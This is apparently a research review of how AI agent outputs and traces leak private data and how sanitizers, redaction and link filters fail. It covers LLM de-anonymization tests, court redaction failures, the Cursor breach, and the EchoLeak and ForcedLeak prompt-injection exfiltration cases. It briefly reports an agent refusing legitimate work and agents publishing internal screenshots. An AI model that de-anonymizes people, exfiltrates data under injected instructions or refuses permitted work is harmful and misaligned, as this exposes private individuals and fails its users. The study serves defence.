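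GLM-5.3 Flash had a similarly even split. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, relied on discovery three to five times as often as on checking a guess. A safeguard that only restricts search can therefore affect models very differently even when their accuracy is nearly the same.

The team kept r/IAmA pages out of the search results, but the models' training data may have included the same pages. Memorization probably matters less for people with little public presence, such as the surgeon at Tarnwick General, because a model is much less likely to have memorized details about them.

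Finding the right page was the hardest step. Even the best configuration brought up the person's name in search results for only 53% of the interviews, but once the name appeared, the models identified the person 91% of the time. When they failed to identify the person even though the name had appeared, they named a specific wrong person in 82% of cases, so a stranger could be blamed for what the interviewee said.

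### Masking names and changing facts

The team next tested protections on 143 of the interviews, chosen only from those that at least one of 12 model configurations had already identified. Before any protection, three models identified 97% of this sample, about twice their rate for all 822 people.

| Protection | Average of 12 configurations | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
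| Names and other entities masked | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Entities masked, then text paraphrased | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Text unchanged, but model told to protect privacy | 21.6% | 58.0% |

Microsoft's Presidio masked the interviews, changing only 0.42% of the characters. It had little left to find because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a period of years. According to *AgentDoxx*, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews.

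That figure may be too low. It equals the score of the best single configuration, Kimi K3, so it can be right only if no other configuration identified anyone Kimi K3 missed. With false details, by comparison, at least one configuration succeeded on 69% of the interviews, while the best one reached 57%.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on real text, their 53 identifiable Anthropic interviews. After Presidio masked the interviews, the three attacking models still identified 26, 27 and 40 of the people. Both tests may slightly overstate how well masking works, because they used only interviews whose subjects a model had already identified. A second attempt would probably miss some of those people even in the unmasked text.

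Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better than masking and changed only 0.85% of the characters. However, the team had a list of the true facts about each person, which an ordinary sanitizer would not have. Some facts remained in passages that the replacements did not reach. Several models also labeled the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. Replacement also puts wrong dates and places in the log, which makes it unusable for an engineer who could have worked with gaps.

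### Identification without a request

In all these tests the model was trying to identify someone, but Ko and colleagues also studied agents that had another task. They gave each agent two tables of ten records, one anonymized and one not, with a single person in both. Then they asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. The person would usually be harder to identify in real data, with thousands of records and many near matches, but agents routinely compare tables like these.

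In the same study, Ko and colleagues also tested real chat logs, which resemble agent traces more closely than interviews do. They took 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group and masked names, email addresses and file paths. They then gave all the conversations to an agent with web search and, this time, asked it to identify people. The agent correctly named one member of the group, which had at most 12 possible users. No single conversation identified the person, but the agent combined an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of events across conversations. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the possibilities to a broad group. Ko and colleagues say that such cases "cannot establish how often such linkage occurs in practice".

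### When a model finds the name but withholds it

The last safeguard in the *AgentDoxx* table leaves the text unchanged and adds an instruction not to identify anyone. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than under any other protection in the table, but the effect varied by model. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting but rose slightly for Llama 4 Maverick, from 42.7% to 47.6%. The safeguard also depends on the agent's operator including the instruction, which someone trying to unmask an interviewee can leave out.

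Across the 12 configurations and 143 interviews, the models gave 1,716 answers, naming someone in 727 and withholding a name in 989. Of the 989, 58% still described the person, often with an occupation, an employer and a research area. One gave two institutions and an unusual job title, which would probably be enough to find the person with a search. In 37% of the 989, the person's name had already appeared in the model's search results.

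That 37% is an imperfect measure of how often the models had identified the person. A model may have missed the right name in a long list of results, or may have had the name in memory without searching for it. But the searches can also expose someone. In one case, a model put the person's real name into two of its eight queries, received eight pages that named the person, and returned an empty answer.

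Checking only the final answer would miss this, and would make Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting look equally safe, because both scored 0% accuracy under the privacy instruction. Gemini's searches brought up the right name for 62% of the interviews, and nearly all of its refusals described the evidence. Terra's searches did so for 18%, and 94% of its refusals were empty.

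In Ko and colleagues' tests, a privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's identification rate from 98% to 3% when the user asked about a specific person, but its task completion score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate work. GPT-5's identification rate fell from 85% to 2% with little loss of usefulness. These rates count what the agents revealed in conversation, so they could miss a name that an agent worked out but did not reveal.

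Suppose the contractor at Tarnwick asks an agent to summarize the week's messages and protect everyone's privacy. The agent looks up the hospital's staff page to check a detail, then writes a summary that mentions only "the surgeon". A scan of the summary would find no name. But the agent's trace now contains her name alongside the dates of her absences, and the search provider may have a record of the query. The contractor would have to check the agent's queries and search results, as well as its summary, to catch this.

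## Audits and cases: redaction failures in courts and governments

Courts and government agencies are supposed to remove private details from the millions of documents they publish. When they fail, they expose real secrets, not test data planted by researchers. Most of these failures were human errors, because lawyers and officials decide what to hide and usually draw the black boxes themselves. The cases are therefore better evidence of how redaction can fail than of how often automatic sanitizers fail.

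### Social Security numbers in court filings

Anyone with an account can read most US federal court filings through PACER, the courts' online records system. Federal rules require filers to shorten Social Security, taxpayer and bank account numbers to their last four digits, birth dates to the year, and children's names to initials, but court clerks do not have to check that they have done so.

The best base rate comes from *Unredacted Personally Identifiable Information in Federal Court PACER Documents* (2026), a study by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. The researchers searched nearly 4.7 million documents from 2022 and found 22,391 unredacted Social Security or taxpayer numbers in about 4,500 of them (0.10%). The numbers belonged to 8,300 people, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judiciary Moves to Bolster Privacy Protections in Federal Court Filings*.

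Filers had tried to hide 7,669 of these numbers, about a third, but left them in the files. One civil case supplied 6,198 of those failed attempts, so the overall share overstates how common they are in ordinary filings. Excluding those, filers had tried to hide only 1,471 of the remaining 16,193 numbers, or 9%, and had made no attempt to hide the rest. Failed redactions seem to cluster by case much as scanner misses cluster by format, presumably because a legal team uses the same faulty method on every page.

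Cecil, Cort and colleagues (2015) counted Social Security numbers in documents filed in November 2013. The study covered nearly 4 million documents, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

| | Filed in November 2013 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents searched | Nearly 4 million | Nearly 4.7 million |
| Documents with an exposed number | 5,437 (0.14%) | About 4,500 (0.10%) |
| Exposed numbers, counting repeats | 16,811 | 22,391 |
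| People affected | 5,031 | 8,300 |
| People affected per million documents | About 1,300 | About 1,800 |

The share of documents with an exposed number fell by nearly a third, but the number of people affected per million documents rose by about 40%. The big civil case could explain the whole rise, because if it exposed more than about 2,400 people, the other filings from 2022 affected no more people per million documents than those from 2013. The comparison is rough, since the later study also counted taxpayer numbers and the earlier one covered a single month.

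In 2022 Senator Ron Wyden used the older figures to estimate that the courts had published roughly half a million documents containing personal data since 2015. His estimate assumes that November 2013 was a typical month and that nothing improved afterward. At the 2022 rate, with the same volume of filings, the total would be closer to 350,000. Wyden's letter to the Chief Justice is one reason the courts have proposed changes to their privacy rules.

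The 0.10% figure is the share of all documents that exposed a Social Security number. It isn't a false-negative rate, because most documents probably never contained one. If 45,000 of the documents from 2022 contained a number before redaction, filers failed to redact it in about 10% of those. If 450,000 did, they failed in about 1%. Nobody can tell from the published files which is closer, because properly redacted numbers can't be counted.

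Audits also search by pattern, so they share some of the weaknesses of secret scanners. A search for nine digits can miss a number that is typed in words, split across two lines, or blurred in a scan. The courts asked the Federal Judicial Center to estimate how often filings expose children's names, which are even harder to find because they look like any other names. The true number of exposures is therefore probably higher than the count. However, some of the counted exposures broke no rule, because people who file their own details unredacted give up the rule's protection.

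### Text left under the box

A cover-only redaction hides text on the page but leaves it in the file. A PDF stores words and shapes as separate objects, so drawing a black rectangle over a name adds a shape without removing the name. A reader can then select the area, copy it and paste the hidden words elsewhere.

In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, put black bars over sensitive passages in a court filing but left the text underneath. Reporters copied the text and learned that prosecutors accused Manafort of sharing campaign polling data with Konstantin Kilimnik, an associate whom the FBI had linked to Russian intelligence. The lawyers had marked the right passages, so they would have received a perfect score on a recall test that only measured which passages were marked.

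Timothy B. Lee (2011) looked for failures of this kind in 1.8 million PACER documents collected by RECAP, a free public archive he had helped build. His software found about 2,000 documents with what looked like redaction boxes and checked for text underneath, and Lee then read the suspicious ones. He confirmed 194 failures. About 130 came from commercial lawsuits in which companies had tried to hide trade secrets such as sales figures. Others exposed medical details or the names of witnesses and jurors.

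Those figures suggest that about one in ten documents with boxes had a failed redaction, but the share among documents that actually contained redactions could be much higher. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) tested Lee's method of finding boxes and reports that it treats every black rectangle as a redaction. Nearly all the rectangles it flagged in the paper's sample of RECAP pages were something else. If many of Lee's 2,000 documents contained no redactions, the 194 failures came from a smaller group. The count of 194 is unaffected, since Lee checked those failures by hand.

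Bland and colleagues searched RECAP with a stricter method, which checks whether all the pixels covering a letter have the same color. They found 710 documents with readable text under the boxes, in many cases entire paragraphs. Raw counts can overstate the problem. In hand checks, 4% of the documents the software flagged were false alarms, and another 7% were harmless, for example because the filer had replaced the hidden text with the word "REDACTED". The 710 documents aren't evidence that the problem has grown since 2011, because the archive has grown too.

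Faulty software causes some redaction failures. Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools that an ordinary user would find in a web search, and two of them left the redacted text in the document.

| What remained after redaction | Tools |
|---|---|
| The full text | PDFzorro, PDFescape Online |
| The exact width of the gap and the position of nearby letters | PdfElement, Qoppa PDF Studio, Foxit PDF Pro, Nitro PDF |
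| The width of the gap, exactly or nearly | Opentext Brava, iText pdfSweep |
| The approximate width of the gap, in an image of the page | Rapid Redact, redactpdf.com, Adobe Acrobat |

The results also depended on settings. PDFzorro removed the text if the user also chose to lock the file, and Acrobat kept exact letter positions if the user delayed saving. The developers may have fixed some of these problems since, and Bland and colleagues reported the two worst tools to their makers. But a user of either tool would have clicked a redaction button, seen a black box and had no reason to doubt that the text was gone.

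### Removed words that leave a gap

The other nine tools deleted the hidden words but left everything else on the page in place. The gap is therefore as wide as the missing word, and in most fonts different words have different widths.

Suppose the Tarnwick message were a PDF in Times New Roman, and one of these tools removed the surgeon's surname. "Okafor" is 5,802 units wide, based on the letter widths that Bland and colleagues list. If the hospital also had surgeons called Turner (5,574), Walker (6,027) and Gruber (5,802), the gap would rule out Turner and Walker but not Gruber. At ordinary print size, Turner is about half a millimeter narrower than Okafor, which is hard to judge by eye, but a PDF records positions far more finely.

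Microsoft Word makes the leak worse. The letter widths it uses to lay out a line differ slightly from those in the finished PDF, so it shifts some letters to compensate when it saves the file. It adds up the error from left to right, and whenever the total passes a small threshold, it shifts a letter and resets the total. The letters of "Okafor" contribute to that total, so they affect which later letters Word shifts and by how much. A tool that deletes the name but keeps those shifts leaves a trace of it in the spacing of the visible words that follow. Bland and colleagues took several months to work out Word's rules.

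To measure the leak, they simulated redactions in *New York Times* articles. They put each candidate from a list into the same gap and recorded which candidates left identical traces. The table shows the results for surnames in 10-point type, with common surnames weighted more heavily. Identifying a surname takes 13.1 bits on average, and each bit halves the number of candidates.

| How the page was made | Bits leaked | Chance of guessing the surname |
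|---|---|---|
| Courier, where every letter has the same width | 2.7 | Not given |
| Times New Roman, no shifts | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007 to 2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, no shifts | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, Word 2007 to 2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

Calibri, Word's default font for many years, does worst because its letters vary more in width. The best guess was right 38% of the time for a full name that appears in voter records.

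These results are for an attacker who already knows that the missing word is a surname and has a list that includes it, because the method can only test guesses. It also works badly when a redaction covers several words in a row, and real documents often pass through other software that alters the letter positions. In the public records they searched, Bland and colleagues found over 300 vulnerable redactions where the text had been removed, and over 6,000 with the simpler failure, where the text was still under the box.

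A short list of candidates makes the attack much easier. Tarnwick General has 12 women surgeons, so an attacker needs fewer than four bits of information to pick one out. Even in Courier, the length of the surname gives 2.7 bits, which would leave about two of the 12 on average.

Numbers and keys are safer. Digits nearly always have the same width, so the gap left by a redacted Social Security number reveals almost nothing. A random 16-character key of letters and digits holds about 95 bits, and leaking 10 or 15 of those bits would still leave far too many possibilities to try.

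### Details that nobody marked

Most of the exposed numbers in the court study were left in plain view, but a detail can also go unredacted because the person checking the file never sees it. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request about how many officers and staff it had at each rank. The spreadsheet it sent contained the totals, but also a hidden worksheet of source data listing the surname, initials, rank, location and department of 9,483 people, effectively the whole force.

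The file was on a public website for less than three hours, but that was long enough for people to copy it. Paramilitary groups still target police officers in Northern Ireland, and some officers hide their job even from relatives. The UK's data protection regulator later fined the force £750,000.

Anyone could read the surnames directly from a hidden sheet in the spreadsheet, and no redaction had failed. The staff who prepared the answer were thinking about the totals, and several people approved the file without finding the extra sheet. A name detector run on the whole file would probably have caught thousands of surnames at once, but one that read only the visible sheet would have reported that the file was clean.

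### Names that the context gives away

In October 2020 a federal court unsealed a deposition that Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, had given in a lawsuit in 2016. The court had blacked out many names, both in the testimony and in the index at the end, which listed the deposition's words alphabetically with their page numbers. But the blacked-out names were still in alphabetical order in the index. Reporters at *Slate* used the visible words above and below each gap to work out how the missing name began, then used the page numbers to find the passages where it appeared. They identified several well-known people this way.

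Software had produced the index from the full text before anyone decided what to hide. An index of the Tarnwick message would likewise show the surgeon's surname as a gap between "needs" and "old". Of the two surgeons' names, only Okafor fits there alphabetically. A reader with both the index and the width of the gap would therefore know which of the two needed cover, though neither clue would identify the surgeon from a full staff list.

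Court records can also expose a person through another document. *Privacy Concern Regarding Social Security and Immigration Opinions* (Hodges, 2018), a memo from the federal judges' committee on court administration, describes this problem in disability benefits and immigration cases. The files contain so much medical and personal information that the rules keep most of them off the internet, and people have to visit the courthouse to read them. Judges' opinions are exempt, even though they repeat many of the same details, and anyone could find them by searching Google for the person's full name. Hodges called this "a self-defeating scenario".

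The committee suggested that judges use only a first name and last initial in these opinions. It had considered initials alone, but the Social Security Administration objected, and the committee agreed that initials alone would produce an unmanageable number of cases with identical titles. People needed some of the identifying detail to do their work, as they do with a commit code in an error log.

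Hodges also acknowledged that a determined reader could still get the full name from the docket, the court's public list of filings in a case. The change was meant to stop people from coming across someone's medical history in a search engine, and it may do that well, but it gives little protection from an employer or relative who is already looking. Unusually, the memo states this risk, so a judge who follows its advice has less reason to think that the person is anonymous.

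### The Epstein files

The US Justice Department's release of its Epstein files shows how easily people confuse these failures. A law passed in November 2025 required the department to publish the files while protecting Epstein's victims, and the first large batch came out that December. Within days, people were sharing passages they had recovered by copying the text under black boxes, and many concluded that the department had botched the redaction of the whole release.

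The recoverable text came from court filings that the department had posted alongside its own files. One was a complaint by the US Virgin Islands against the executors of Epstein's estate. Since these filings came from earlier lawsuits, someone outside the department may have drawn the redaction boxes.

The PDF Association, an industry body for the file format, examined the main datasets from the December release and found them correctly redacted. The pages were images, and the black areas were part of those images, so there was no text underneath to copy. An image can still show the approximate width of a redacted word, which might help someone guess a short name.

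The more serious failure came with the next release, on January 30, 2026, when the department published more than three million further pages. Victims' lawyers soon found their clients' unredacted names in them. The department took down several thousand documents and media files that might identify victims, and blamed technical and human error. The quality of the redaction method made no difference to the exposed names, because nobody had applied it to them. Nobody could have predicted this from the PDF Association's result for the December datasets, since checking that every black box is sound doesn't show whether any are missing.

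### From court files to agent messages

Letter positions are a problem in PDFs and page images, but plain text doesn't contain them. A sanitizer that replaces "Okafor" with "[NAME]" in a chat message deletes the original characters and leaves a placeholder of the same length for every name. Some sanitizers, however, preserve the original length. In the *RAT-Bench* tests, Azure's service turned "None" into "N***", keeping the first letter and replacing each of the others with an asterisk. The length reveals about as much as a gap in a fixed-width font like Courier, which is little if the name could belong to anyone in the country but a lot if it belongs to someone on a small team. A fixed placeholder reveals neither the length nor the first letter.

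Cover-only redaction occurs mostly in PDFs, but agents produce PDFs, slides and spreadsheets as well as messages. An agent that responds to "black out the names" by drawing rectangles over them would repeat the mistake of Manafort's lawyers, and one that builds a summary sheet from a staff list could leave the list in a hidden tab. A sanitizer that checks only the agent's reply would miss both. Similarly, a monitoring screen can show dots in place of a password while the stored trace still contains it.

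Unmarked details and contextual clues are just as much a problem in agent outputs. A sanitizer masks only what its patterns, labels or instructions cover, and agents constantly write lists, filenames and tables that can reveal masked entries in much the same way as the Maxwell index. If the Tarnwick agent posts a rota sorted by surname and the sanitizer masks one name between Novak and Osei, anyone with a staff list can probably work out the name.

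The failure rates carry over much less well to agent outputs. A paralegal may miss one number in a long filing, but software treats the same string the same way every time. That consistency helps when the rules are right, but if a rule is wrong, the failures may resemble the 6,198 failed redactions in one civil case more than thousands of unrelated slips. Opposing lawyers, reporters and researchers also read court filings, and they discovered several of these failures by trying to copy text. Few people read an agent's stored traces so closely, so a faulty rule there could expose the same kind of detail for much longer.

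## Incidents and coverage gaps in deployed agents

In the fall of 2026, an attacker closely read the stored agent traces of Cursor, a company whose coding tool runs AI agents on its customers' software. Some of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had not redacted. The attacker used them to get into the company's internal tools and eventually into its extension marketplace, where users download add-ons.

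### How the attack on Cursor unfolded

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, 2026, describes the attack in roughly these steps:

1. Cursor had given an access key for a storage bucket to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran AI models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker obtained it.
2. The attacker used the key to copy agent traces from the bucket. Most dated from 2025, and all came from sessions that Cursor was allowed to use for training because the users had not turned on its Privacy Mode.
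3. A small number of the traces contained credentials that "had not been redacted". Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor uses.
4. Those services held archived source code, support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that customers had sent to the support team.
5. On October 29, the attacker used a stolen credential to plant tampered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's marketplace. They were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one.

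*Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the tampered extension gathered information about the computer it ran on and tried to open a connection back to the attacker. The attacker had changed only the stored copies that Cursor's marketplace served, so anyone who checked the original source, the public registry Open VSX, would have found nothing wrong. Cursor reports that the attacker never reached its production systems or the code it ships, and that it blocked the last activity it saw on November 1.

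Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials in the copied traces, but those credentials gave the attacker further access. Cursor had made the bucket read-only, so the attacker could not use the key from Fireworks to change anything in it, but that limit did not apply to the credentials inside the traces. Since most of the traces were from 2025, some of those credentials had probably kept working for many months after an agent recorded them.

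The harm also reached people who had nothing to do with the missed secrets. The tampered extension put users at risk if they requested certain versions of it on October 29, and probably few of them had a credential in the traces.

The 0.01% is a share of all Cursor's customers, not the miss rate of its redaction. Nearly all of those customers had nothing in the bucket, since the copied traces came from fewer than 0.05% of users. Suppose a company has a million customers, the traces of 500 leak, and 100 of those 500 have a credential exposed. That is 0.01% of customers but 20% of the people whose traces leaked. Even a good scanner could produce a result like this, because each secret is another chance for a miss. If each person's traces held 20 secrets, a scanner with 99% recall and independent misses would miss at least one secret for about 18% of the 500. Cursor's real figures could be much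 lower, because it gave only upper limits.

Cursor says almost nothing else about redaction in its description of the attack. It doesn't specify whether a scanner checked these traces and missed the credentials, or whether the traces were never scanned. Better detection rules would help only in the first case. Cursor also doesn't say what types of credentials remained in the traces or how many others it had removed.

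It is also unclear whose credentials they were. A customer's key would not normally open services that Cursor's own staff use, so some of the traces may have come from employees using the product. Cursor has since added secret scanning to all its code repositories and extended scanning to "other internal data sources", which may or may not include stored traces. Scanning traces would not have caught the credentials in the support emails, because customers had sent those to Cursor directly.

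At Together AI, another company that runs models for customers, the leak began when a coding agent working in a public GitHub repository published a token that gave access to a private collection of stored prompts. Someone then downloaded the prompts and searched them for credentials. Cornelißen (2026) summarizes the company's disclosure in *Dragos*, a German article on stolen prompts. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Fireworks disclosed a second incident, which exposed customer data and some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app.

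### Parts of a session that go unscanned

Product documentation can be more explicit than incident reports about what a sanitizer skips. Grafana offers one sanitizer for the session records it stores and separate pattern rules for requests on their way to the model. The first does not mask secrets until a developer turns it on, and neither covers everything:

| Part of a session | Sanitizer for stored records | Pattern rules for requests |
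|---|---|---|
| System prompts, tool arguments, tool results | Yes | Yes |
| User messages | Only if the developer opts in | Yes |
| The model's replies | Documentation conflicts | Only when a later request includes them |
| The model's reasoning | Documentation conflicts | No |

By default, the sanitizer doesn't change user messages, because people sometimes paste in text that has to stay intact, such as a database query. This means that any passwords they paste in also stay unmasked. The pattern rules skip the model's reasoning because masking a key there would invalidate the provider's signature, a code that shows whether anyone has altered the text.

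The conflict in the table comes from two passages on the same page. According to one, the sanitizer checks all of the model's text and reasoning for well-known key formats. According to the other, it doesn't scan generated text, and anything sensitive in a reply reaches the stored trace unmodified. One of them may be out of date, but a developer who read only the first would assume that replies were safe to store. The developer could check by having a test agent write a dummy key and then looking for it in the trace.

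Grafana suggests adding a separate check on replies after the model has written them. That check works on complete replies, so it can't scan a reply as it streams to a user's screen.

Developers write the pattern rules themselves, which creates smaller gaps. Grafana's sample rule for US Social Security numbers looks for groups of three, two and four digits separated by hyphens, so it would miss a number typed with spaces. Grafana also offers a language model that flags combinations of details identifying a private individual. It might catch the description of the Tarnwick surgeon, which no pattern rule would. But it adds another model call to every request it checks, which gives companies a reason to use it sparingly.

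Any sanitizer can also crash or time out. Its developer has to decide whether the software then blocks the text, which may stop the agent's work, or lets it through unscanned. When a message has no placeholders, readers usually can't tell whether the sanitizer found nothing, skipped that part of the session or never ran.

Agent software also writes files that few people think of as output. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the user can tell it not to ask again, and the program saves the approval in a file that can include the command and any password in it. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets exposed through these approvals in 1,994 repositories. They included database passwords, API keys and login credentials for servers. A sanitizer that checks only an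 agent's messages and tool calls would miss secrets in these files. Developers might have caught many of them by running an ordinary secret scanner on the repository before publishing it.

### Screenshots

In September 2026, the security group Glow Labs found that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations on GitHub. Ticong (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* that the agents had relied on public workarounds for sharing screenshots. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the images included billing records. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, uses the name "PixelLeak", which appears to refer to the same leak.

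Suppose a developer at Tarnwick General asks an agent to fix the layout of a billing page. The agent takes a screenshot to show that the fix works and uploads it where the developer's browser can load it. If that location is public, the patients' bills in the screenshot are exposed. A scanner checking the agent's message finds only a sentence about the layout and the address of an image, so it masks nothing and passes the message as clean.

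Character recognition would let a scanner read the words in the images, but the scanner would still have to flag them as sensitive. A bill may show a treatment and a price but no password or identity number. The agents had also put the images in the wrong place, which masking a few words in each one wouldn't have fixed.

The average is roughly 40 images per organization, but the spread may be very uneven, because one team whose agent repeats the same workaround every day could publish hundreds.

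### What a link carries

A link can reveal information in its address and also give access to more. Suppose the Tarnwick agent posts this one, which opens a staffing page without a login:

`rota.tarnwick.example/heart-unit/cover?staff=okafor&from=2026-03-03&key=h7Kq2Vx9`

| Part of the address | What it gives a reader |
|---|---|
| rota.tarnwick.example | The hospital, and the name of its staffing system |
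| /heart-unit/cover | The department, and the fact that someone there needs cover |
| staff=okafor | The surgeon's surname |
| from=2026-03-03 | The date her absence begins |
| key=h7Kq2Vx9 | The page itself |

A secret scanner with a rule for "key=" might mask the last part of the address and leave the rest. Outsiders then couldn't open the page, but they would still learn who is away and when. A name detector may miss "okafor" because it appears in lowercase in the middle of an address rather than in a sentence. A shortened link may consist of a few random characters that reveal nothing, yet it opens the same page.

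Removing the whole link leaves the text around it. "Her leave request is at [PRIVATE LINK]" still discloses that she has asked for leave. Many programs let a writer display a label in place of the address, and a filter that strips the address may leave a label such as "Dr Okafor's treatment dates". Chat programs often load a linked page and show its title in a preview below the message. If a sanitizer edits the message afterward without deleting the preview, the title remains visible.

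An attacker can also get private text out of a company by tricking an assistant into putting it in a link to the attacker's site. If the link is an image's address, many programs load it automatically, which sends the text to the attacker without a click.

Some assistants therefore load content only from a list of approved sites. The list works only if attackers can't receive what the assistant sends to those sites, and researchers have found cases where they could.

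The best-known case is EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An email from a stranger could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, to send out private data it could read on the user's behalf, without the user clicking anything. Copilot had a filter for outside links, but it missed some ways of writing them. An approved Microsoft service could also forward requests to other sites. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said it had affected no customers.

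In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building business agents. Salesforce's list of approved web domains still included one whose registration had expired. The researchers bought the domain for about five dollars and showed that an agent could send customer data to it. Salesforce has since taken back the domain and tightened its checks. Researchers demonstrated both flaws, which is good evidence that link filters can fail but doesn't show how often criminals exploit such failures.

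Approving a site also doesn't keep its private links private. The hospital would approve its own staffing system, so a filter that allows approved sites would leave the link above untouched. Nearly every software company has probably approved GitHub, where the agents posted their screenshots. Checking links against OpenAI's index of public pages is stricter, because an address with newly inserted private text would not be in the index. But that check doesn't hide a private link from people who read the message.

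### How quickly people use what leaks

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment on what happens to secrets after they reach an AI service. Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial security company, sent nearly two million prompts to widely used services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained unique links and decoy credentials, including working AWS keys for empty accounts. If anyone used a decoy, the team could trace it to the prompt it came from.

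*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three companies that host AI models, and that none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred decoy AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to create new users. The decoys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

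Cornelißen reports that the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attackers were reading prompts as they arrived, so cleaning the model's replies or the stored traces would not have protected the secrets in them.

Other thieves act even faster. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that offered files of fake AWS credentials to anyone who asked for them. One operator stole 53 credentials over six days and tried them within ten seconds of each theft. A nightly scan of a company's public files would usually find a key like that too late. Replacing old keys is still worthwhile, since an attacker may not find a leaked key until a year later, as in the Cursor attack.

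People and software followed the decoy links too, sometimes much later. *Data Processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that one Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models. The same was true of about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", a setting under which a provider should not routinely store prompts. Another link appeared in a company chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes, according to Cornelißen. A large US provider fetched a third link more than two months after a single request.

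Some of this may be well meant. The Chinese AI company MiniMax has acknowledged that its security monitoring extracted and logged links from some requests, and automatically opened some of those links. It has switched this off on the routes where it has confirmed the problem, and reports no sign that outsiders received the prompts. Opening a link to a public page does little harm, but opening the link to Dr Okafor's leave request downloads the leave request.

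OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many model providers, responded to data processing incidents by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (OpenRouter, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). An endpoint is a provider's access point for a particular model. Some endpoints lost the status only as a precaution.

Dragos put its decoys in prompts, so the results don't measure how often agents leak secrets or how often sanitizers miss them. The results also set only a lower limit on how many prompts somebody read, because a thief can copy a key and never use it. The two million prompts are a smaller sample than they seem. The number of providers matters more, because prompts sent to the same provider are exposed to the same weaknesses.

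### The missing counts

Incident reports cover only leaks that somebody noticed. Without the decoys, the three hacked providers might still not know about the attackers. Reports can show that a failure is possible and trace its consequences, as Cursor's does, but they rarely include the figures needed to calculate a failure rate.

Apiiro's count of 2,539 secrets is hard to interpret without knowing how many repositories contain saved approvals but no secret. The figure of 13,000 screenshots is also hard to interpret without a count of the screenshots that agents stored safely. Either number could reflect a common failure or a rare one in a very widely used product. The companies that publish such findings often sell security products, so they have a reason to lead with their biggest number.

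Leaks that a sanitizer prevented are even harder to count. Suppose two companies each lose traces that contain ten unmasked credentials. One company's sanitizer had masked 9,990 others, and the other company's had masked ten. The sanitizers' recall was 99.9% and 50%, but the companies' incident reports could be identical.

Counting every masked item in a company's logs would not solve this, because outsiders would never have seen most of those logs. In stolen traces, however, each real credential that a sanitizer had masked was one fewer for the attacker to try. Cursor could count the placeholders in the copied traces, check a sample for false alarms, and compare the total with the number of exposed credentials it found. This would give a rough estimate of recall on real agent traces, although the estimate would be too high if Cursor's search had also missed some credentials. If the traces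 contained no placeholders, the redaction probably never ran on them.

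## Whether sanitization makes people overconfident

No experiment found so far tests whether people share AI agents' output more freely because a sanitizer has checked it. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that varied how much control people had over their answers, and from small studies of tools that redact what people type into chatbots. Whether the effects in these studies are large enough to matter depends partly on how much extra sharing would cancel out what a sanitizer removes.

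### What a clean scan means

Suppose Tarnwick General's agents send 100,000 messages, and 2,000 of them (2%) contain a secret. A scanner with 88% recall, which was Gitleaks's recall on distinct secrets in the 2023 comparison, catches 1,760 of these and misses 240. If it raises no false alarms, it marks 98,240 messages as clean, and about 1 in 409 of those still contains a secret, compared with 1 in 50 before the scan. A clean result is therefore evidence that a message is safe.

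A clean result is much weaker evidence about a batch of messages than about a single message. If missed secrets are scattered at random, someone who forwards 100 messages that passed sanitization has about a 22% chance of including at least one secret. With 1,000 messages, the chance is 91%.

The meaning of "clean" also depends on where the text came from. If a share *p* of messages contain a secret and the scanner's recall is *r*, the chance that a clean message still contains one is:

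*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

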